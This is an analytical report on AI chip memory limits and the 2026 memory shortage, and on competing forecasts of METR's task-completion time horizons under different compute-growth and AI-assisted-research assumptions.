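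*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that rates chips by their memory and chip-to-chip links as well as their arithmetic. Epoch AI's figure of 4.6× growth in a year in capacity to run agents comes from this index. A Russian trade-press report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the details. The index assumes a task with 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones per request. By this measure, one chip in Nvidia's GB300 system is equivalent to eight H200s. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300, supplied about 73% of the world's capacity for such work but only half of its peak arithmetic capacity.

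The assumption about the cache makes a large difference. In May 2026, Epoch AI had calculated growth of about 3.4× a year for both long and short prompts, but it assumed that the chips process each prompt from the start, which is mostly arithmetic. Memory matters more when the prompt is already in the cache, which is realistic for agents because they repeatedly return to the same long text. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) write in *AgentX* that such work now dominates the use of AI models, and in their test of it, over 95% of the text was already in the cache.

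The 4.6× growth probably won't last. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, so growth in total capacity has to fall towards that rate unless sales speed up again. Moving from the GB300 to Nvidia's next system, the VR200, brings a 2.2-fold gain per chip instead of an eightfold one. The index also ignores software, and in a test with Kimi K3 the GB300 achieved about half the calculated output.

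### How designers save memory

The simplest way to ease memory limits is to store each parameter in fewer bits. A 4-bit parameter takes up a quarter of the space of a 16-bit one, and the chip can read it in a quarter of the time. According to Gholami and colleagues, models can run at 4 bits with little loss of accuracy, but going lower is much harder. Most of this gain is available only once, so forecasters shouldn't expect it to repeat with every generation of chips.

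Designers also trade arithmetic for memory. In training, a chip can discard most intermediate results and recompute them when it needs them, which cuts memory use by up to a factor of five but adds 20% to the arithmetic. Kimi K2.6 stores its cache in compressed form, which roughly quadruples the arithmetic for attention during decoding but leaves the chip far less data to read. Sparse models make the opposite trade, using less arithmetic per token but keeping every parameter in memory.

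In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so each reading of the parameters can produce several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the technique triples the speed of decoding and raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times.

Chip makers have improved the memory itself. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* describes as vertical stacks of memory chips with very wide connections. The newest version, HBM4, doubles the width to 2,048 bits, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). According to the same review, future gains will probably come more from moving less data than from adding arithmetic. Bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each generation, but latency, the delay before data start to arrive, has not improved at all, according to SemiAnalysis'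 *InferenceX Articles*. Latency increasingly limits how fast one user can get tokens.

These methods reduce the memory a model needs, much as algorithmic progress reduces the compute it needs. A chip with twice the memory can do more than twice the work if the model also needs less memory, so the growth rates in hardware specifications understate the growth in what memory can do.

### The shortage of 2026

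In 2026 memory became the scarcest part of the AI supply chain. Mint's *The global memory-chip shortage will cost us all* reports that three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make more than 90% of the world's memory chips. Samsung had slowed construction of a factory two years earlier because demand was weak. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold everything it would make in 2026.

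AI worsened the shortage for other buyers because HBM is difficult to make. Each bit of HBM uses factory capacity that could have produced about three bits of ordinary memory, according to Sharma. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main type of computer memory, was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while shipments were only about 4% higher. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times what it had been a year earlier.

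If AI progress depends on memory, this shortage should have slowed it, but there is little sign that it did. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than before. AI companies outbid other buyers, so much of the cost fell on makers of laptops, phones and game consoles. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* found that the four largest AI chip designers increased their spending on components from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. The shortage is therefore a poor test of what would happen if AI companies themselves could not get memory.

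AI chipmakers can't sustain the present rate of growth for long by outbidding other memory buyers. Epoch AI reports that AI chips used over 90% of HBM production in 2025, so further growth has to come from new factories, better designs or capacity that now makes ordinary memory. Dagens' *Rampant AI demand for memory fuels mounting global chip crunch* puts HBM at 23% of DRAM wafer output in 2026, up from 19%. Converting the remaining wafers to HBM would raise its output a little more than fourfold, enough for about one year of growth in total bandwidth at 4.1× a year. That growth could last somewhat longer with HBM4, which gets more bandwidth from each wafer.

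Memory supply is easier to forecast than inventions because factories take years to build. An analyst quoted by Mint said memory produced in early 2026 came from investments made three or four years earlier, and did not expect new factories to make a meaningful difference until 2028. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell (2026) warns of future overcapacity.

### Memory and ability

Gholami's group and Epoch AI measured how memory affects speed and output, but neither isolated its effect on what models can do. Isolating it would require training models with the same compute and data but different memory limits, then comparing their scores.

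Gholami and colleagues report that researchers designed larger networks each time GPU memory increased, and conclude that more memory would allow new inventions. But the newer GPUs were also faster, so it's unclear from this pattern which improvement mattered. The best direct evidence comes from AlexNet's builders, who named both GPU memory and training time as limits.

The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how much a limit on memory capacity would raise a model's loss. If a developer with Chinchilla's compute budget had room for only half the parameters and used the saved compute to train on twice as much text, the predicted loss would rise by only 0.005, the same as from losing about 17% of the compute. With a quarter of the parameters and four times the text, the effect would be like losing half the compute. More training text can make up for a good deal of missing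 memory, as long as the developer has enough text.

The formula covers pretraining only. Reasoning models and agents probably depend more on memory, because they write long texts one token at a time, both in use and during reinforcement learning. The o3 preview wrote about 56,000 tokens per attempt on ARC-AGI-1, which takes 27 minutes at 35 tokens a second. Doubling memory bandwidth could roughly halve that time, or allow about twice as much reasoning in the same time. Extra attempts raised o3's score by 5 points per tenfold increase in compute. If extra reasoning helped as much, doubling it would add 1.5 points. This estimate is inferred from how the hardware works, and nobody has measured the effect by changing only the memory.

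Worldwide memory bandwidth has grown by 0.61 orders of magnitude a year and arithmetic capacity by 0.53. Over two years the difference adds up to a factor of about 1.5, which is far too small for the scores of AI models to show whether their progress followed bandwidth or arithmetic.

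## Forecasting task length from compute growth

If forecasters knew how AI abilities respond to compute, they could use AI companies' chip-buying plans to predict when models will gain particular abilities. Most attempts use METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Researchers have fitted both a steady exponential and a curve that levels off at a few hours to data from nearly the same models, so their forecasts differ widely.

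### METR's series since 2019

METR introduced the measure in 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, with tasks that ranged from small programming steps to machine-learning projects of about eight hours. For each model it fitted the formula

log-odds of success = β × (log h − log t),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success.

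Most of the horizons below are Lee's rounded versions of METR's estimates. The figure for Opus 4.5 and the interval for Opus 4.6 come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The last row comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
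| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3× a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's latest results on 20 November 2026. Faisal puts the current doubling time at 3.6 months, or growth of about 10× a year, which is almost twice as fast as the old trend on a logarithmic scale.

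In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the horizon for the end of that year. The old trend implied slightly less than 20 hours. She raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up, and gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra reached her upper figure almost four months before the end of the year.

The faster slope is less certain than the table suggests. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its earlier tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. In its January update, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). Errors in those estimates mostly affect the newest models, so they change the slope as well as the level. If the estimates for long tasks were twice the true times, one of the six or seven apparent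 doublings in the last two years would be false, and the doubling time would be about 4.2 months instead of 3.6.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. These times are also estimates, so the update doesn't remove the uncertainty about how long tasks take people.

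### Horizon growth in proportion to compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. They derived their answer in four steps:

1. The horizon, Y, depends on effective training compute: Y = F(A × C), where C is training compute, A is the multiplier from better methods and F is some smooth function.
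2. Methods improve through experiments: dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ. E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much extra compute helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. (This β has nothing to do with METR's.)
3. The growth rate of A is therefore proportional to E^λ/A^β. If E grows steadily, this rate settles where E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so methods end up improving at λ/β times the growth rate of E.
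4. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's research compute, the growth rate of the horizon is γ × (1 + λ/β) × the growth rate of research compute. The factor γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same.

All growth rates here are logarithmic. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant because horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, though γ could in principle change as models grow. A constant γ makes the horizon a power of effective compute, so they conclude that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the horizon.

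For example, suppose research compute has been growing 5× a year and slows to √5×, or about 2.2×, a year. A task horizon that doubled every seven months would then double every 14. Going from one hour to 128 hours takes seven doublings, so it would take just over eight years instead of four.

The horizon of OpenAI's models and the company's research compute grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the compute from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's figures for its spending, with some guesswork about chips and prices. They also estimate that methods improved about 3.5× a year. By these estimates, ten times the training compute would roughly triple the horizon if methods stayed fixed. The rest of a tenfold gain in horizon would come from better methods, which in this model also depend on compute.

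To test whether γ is constant, they compared models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 series. Models within a series share nearly the same methods, so if γ is constant, log horizon plotted against log training compute should form a straight line, with the same slope in both series. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama they also ran METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

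One shared slope accounted for 90.6% of the variation in 30 data points, after each series and benchmark was given its own starting level. The gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, which left the larger ones with relatively little data for their size. Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the minimum compute needed to reach each model's loss with a better balance of size and data. With this adjustment, the shared slope accounted for 94.9% of the variation.

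The test supports a power law over about four orders of magnitude, but it covers only two series, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. It tests only the link from training compute to horizon. The claim that methods improve in proportion to experimental compute rests on data from a period when both grew steadily, which can't show what happens when compute growth slows. Growth in the number of researchers could also explain those data.

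Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, and assumed that growth then continued at the final year's rate. In this projection, compute growth stays close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. A model with a 50% horizon of one month would then arrive in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

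Starting from GPT-6 Astra's horizon gives much earlier dates.

| Doubling time from September 2026 | One working month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (recent trend) | April 2027 | May 2028 |
| 7 months (trend of 2019–2025) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| 14 months (half the old growth rate) | early 2029 | spring 2033 |

On either of the first two trends, models reach a one-month horizon before the projected slowdown begins, so the slowdown would not delay that milestone, but it could delay a one-year horizon by a lot. The length of that delay depends as much on how far models have progressed by 2028 as on how sharply compute growth slows.

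The speed-up is a problem for the model. If the horizon and research compute grow at the same rate, a horizon that grows 10× a year requires research compute to grow 10× a year too. The arithmetic capacity of all AI chips has grown about 3.4× a year. A company can outgrow the total by taking a larger share, but to grow 10× a year for two years, its share would have to rise almost ninefold. More likely, reasoning training made the horizon grow more for a given increase in compute, in which case γ was not constant.

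### When AI helps with the research

Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that compute is the only limit on research, which rules out a software-only singularity (also called a software intelligence explosion). They say that this assumption is contestable and that their forecast holds at most until such a process starts, but the forecast can fail well before then.

The next table shows how much the forecast depends on the assumption. In the starting case, task length doubles every seven months, and growth in compute and better methods contribute equally. The table then halves the growth of compute.

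| What happens to the improvement of methods | New doubling time |
|---|---|
| It depends only on compute, so it halves as well | 14 months |
| It depends equally on compute and researchers, whose number keeps growing as before | 11.2 months |
| It continues at the old pace | 9.3 months |
| AI assistance doubles its pace | 5.6 months |

The second row follows an extension that Whitfill and colleagues sketch in an appendix. In the last row, the horizon grows faster than before even though compute growth has slowed, without anything as dramatic as a singularity.

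The best evidence on which row is realistic comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is based on 11 weeks inside the company. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's low-confidence finding that no clear bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute would stop progress in the next 12 months.

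In the compute-only model, such a speed-up could come only from faster growth in compute or from a change in something the model assumes is constant, but METR attributes most of it to AI assistance. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's cautions that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

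Others have read the same data differently. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's chart without the smaller Sonnet models. The remaining data also fitted well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

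Readers can't settle this because Anthropic redacted parts of its report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs better evidence. Still, the published part is enough to make the compute-only assumption doubtful for the years the forecast covers, though not enough to determine which row of the table a forecaster should use instead.

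### Curves that level off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off, to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where task length grows fastest in hours per year, was 6 June 2025.

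A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR estimated a time horizon of about 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August. The curve therefore implies a ceiling of roughly four hours, or perhaps five on METR's newer set of tasks, where GPT-5 has a longer horizon.

Later measurements contradicted this almost immediately. When the preprint appeared on 9 February 2026, METR had already published a horizon of about five hours for Opus 4.5. Eleven days later it added Opus 4.6, whose interval of 5.3 to 66 hours lies entirely above the ceiling. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is eight to ten times the ceiling.

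METR had already explained that it didn't fit sigmoid curves because the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. Ge and colleagues had to estimate the ceiling from a few models released in 2025, and the next two models overturned their estimate.

Their measure of fit, the mean squared error in the horizon itself (apparently in minutes), also favoured the sigmoid. Missing a horizon of 160 minutes by 10% adds 256 to the sum of squared errors, while predicting 8 minutes for GPT-4 instead of 4 adds only 16. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on the latest models. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors.

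By this measure, the sigmoid had an error of 27 and METR's exponential had an error of 340. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the curves on the same data they used to fit them, and that the two curves were fitted to minimise different errors. The figures mean little because they depend so heavily on how each curve was fitted. A more flexible exponential, which could have reproduced METR's curve exactly, had an error of 2,875 because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the AI models' successes on individual tasks instead.

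Their second model is more interesting. It treats the horizon as the product of two parts, the ability of the base model and the gain from reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

Each part follows its own sigmoid, and the reasoning part is zero for models that don't reason. Progress can continue after one part levels off if the other is still rising. In the fit, the base curve reached its inflection in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was due to reach its own in June 2026. Ge and colleagues conclude that exponential progress will end without new breakthroughs.

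Go programs followed this pattern, with new methods taking over as old ones slowed. OpenAI's pretraining loss fits the dates less well, because it began falling quickly in 2026, after the base curve was supposed to start flattening. Ge and colleagues prove their theorem for a simplified version that is a product of sigmoids. Its growth can only slow down on a logarithmic scale, because the percentage growth of each sigmoid falls from the start. Growth in the fitted model can speed up when reasoning is introduced, but the model has no mechanism for the continued acceleration that METR reports.

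### Success on real research tasks

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are easy to check, involve no other agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and rarely punish mistakes. METR acknowledges all of this. The forecasts above could therefore be accurate for the benchmark but not for useful work.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that benchmarks overstate the length of tasks that models can do in real work. Using data from inside the companies, he finds that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. He also estimated benchmark horizons using the rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five additional points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimates were 33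 times as long as the real horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. The AI 2027 scenario, an influential forecast of very fast progress, was off by a factor of more than 100.

Part of the gap comes from how people are timed. METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person who is new to the project. Somebody who knows the project well, as OpenAI's researchers know theirs, may be up to ten times faster, according to an estimate Naam cites. Adjusting for this could shrink the gap from a factor of 33 to about three. The adjustment doesn't change growth rates, though, and Naam's more important claim is that the real horizon is also growing much more slowly than the benchmark one.

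OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for checking this. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If METR's formula describes these tasks, and the middles of the two ranges are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the horizons are as follows.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
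|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

In the same data, task length therefore grows fast at a 50% success rate and hardly at all at 80%. OpenAI's agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, so their success now falls less steeply with length. The 80% figures are less reliable, because they extend the formula to much shorter tasks than those it was fitted to here. The close match with Naam's 16 minutes is also partly luck. But the calculation suggests that his conclusion about growth depends on his choice of 80%.

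In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls a 50% success rate a low bar and points out that there are no data for 95% or 99%. Mythos Preview has a horizon of 16 hours at 50% and about four hours at 80%. METR's formula gives the same ratio when β is 1, and with that value it gives a horizon of about ten minutes at 99%. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% trends on its own tasks are similar, but OpenAI's figures suggest that this may not hold for real work.

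High success rates are also sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If a fifth of all requests are too vague for anyone to complete, even a perfect model can't exceed 80% at any task length. Naam's adjustment tries to remove such cases, but its size is uncertain. Growth may also be understated, because researchers who see their assistants improve may give them harder tasks of the same length.

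METR's new tests support Naam's view of the work that benchmarks miss. According to Newsroom America, METR's researchers judged new AI evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania accepts Naam's point that benchmark graphs can mislead.

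### Observations that would refute each forecast

If the recent exponential growth continues from 40 hours, the leading model of September 2027 will have a horizon of about 400 hours. On the old seven-month doubling trend, it would be 130 hours. A reliable result near or below 130 hours would show that the recent growth rate had not lasted. METR may struggle to get a reliable result, because a single 400-hour task would take a human tester ten weeks.

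The single sigmoid has already failed. The product of two sigmoids gives a clear prediction for 2027, because the reasoning curve can at most double after its inflection in June 2026 and the base curve should have little left to gain. A horizon of several hundred hours that year would refute it. Its defenders could respond that a new breakthrough had arrived, so the theory is testable only if they state in advance what would count as one.

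Naam's claim about slow growth is the easiest to check, provided OpenAI keeps publishing comparable figures. If the 80% horizon doubles every four months from October 2026, it will pass two hours within a year. If it continues at its March-to-October pace, it will reach only about 25 minutes in that time.

Testing the proportional model requires a company whose compute growth changes while its researchers keep working. If the growth rate halves and the horizon keeps doubling as fast as before, the model is wrong. If the company's methods are also improving faster than before, AI assistance is the likely reason. Whitfill and colleagues expect most of the adjustment to take months, plus the time needed to train and release new models. A two-year slowdown at one large company would therefore be a good test, if the company also disclosed how much compute it used for training and experiments.
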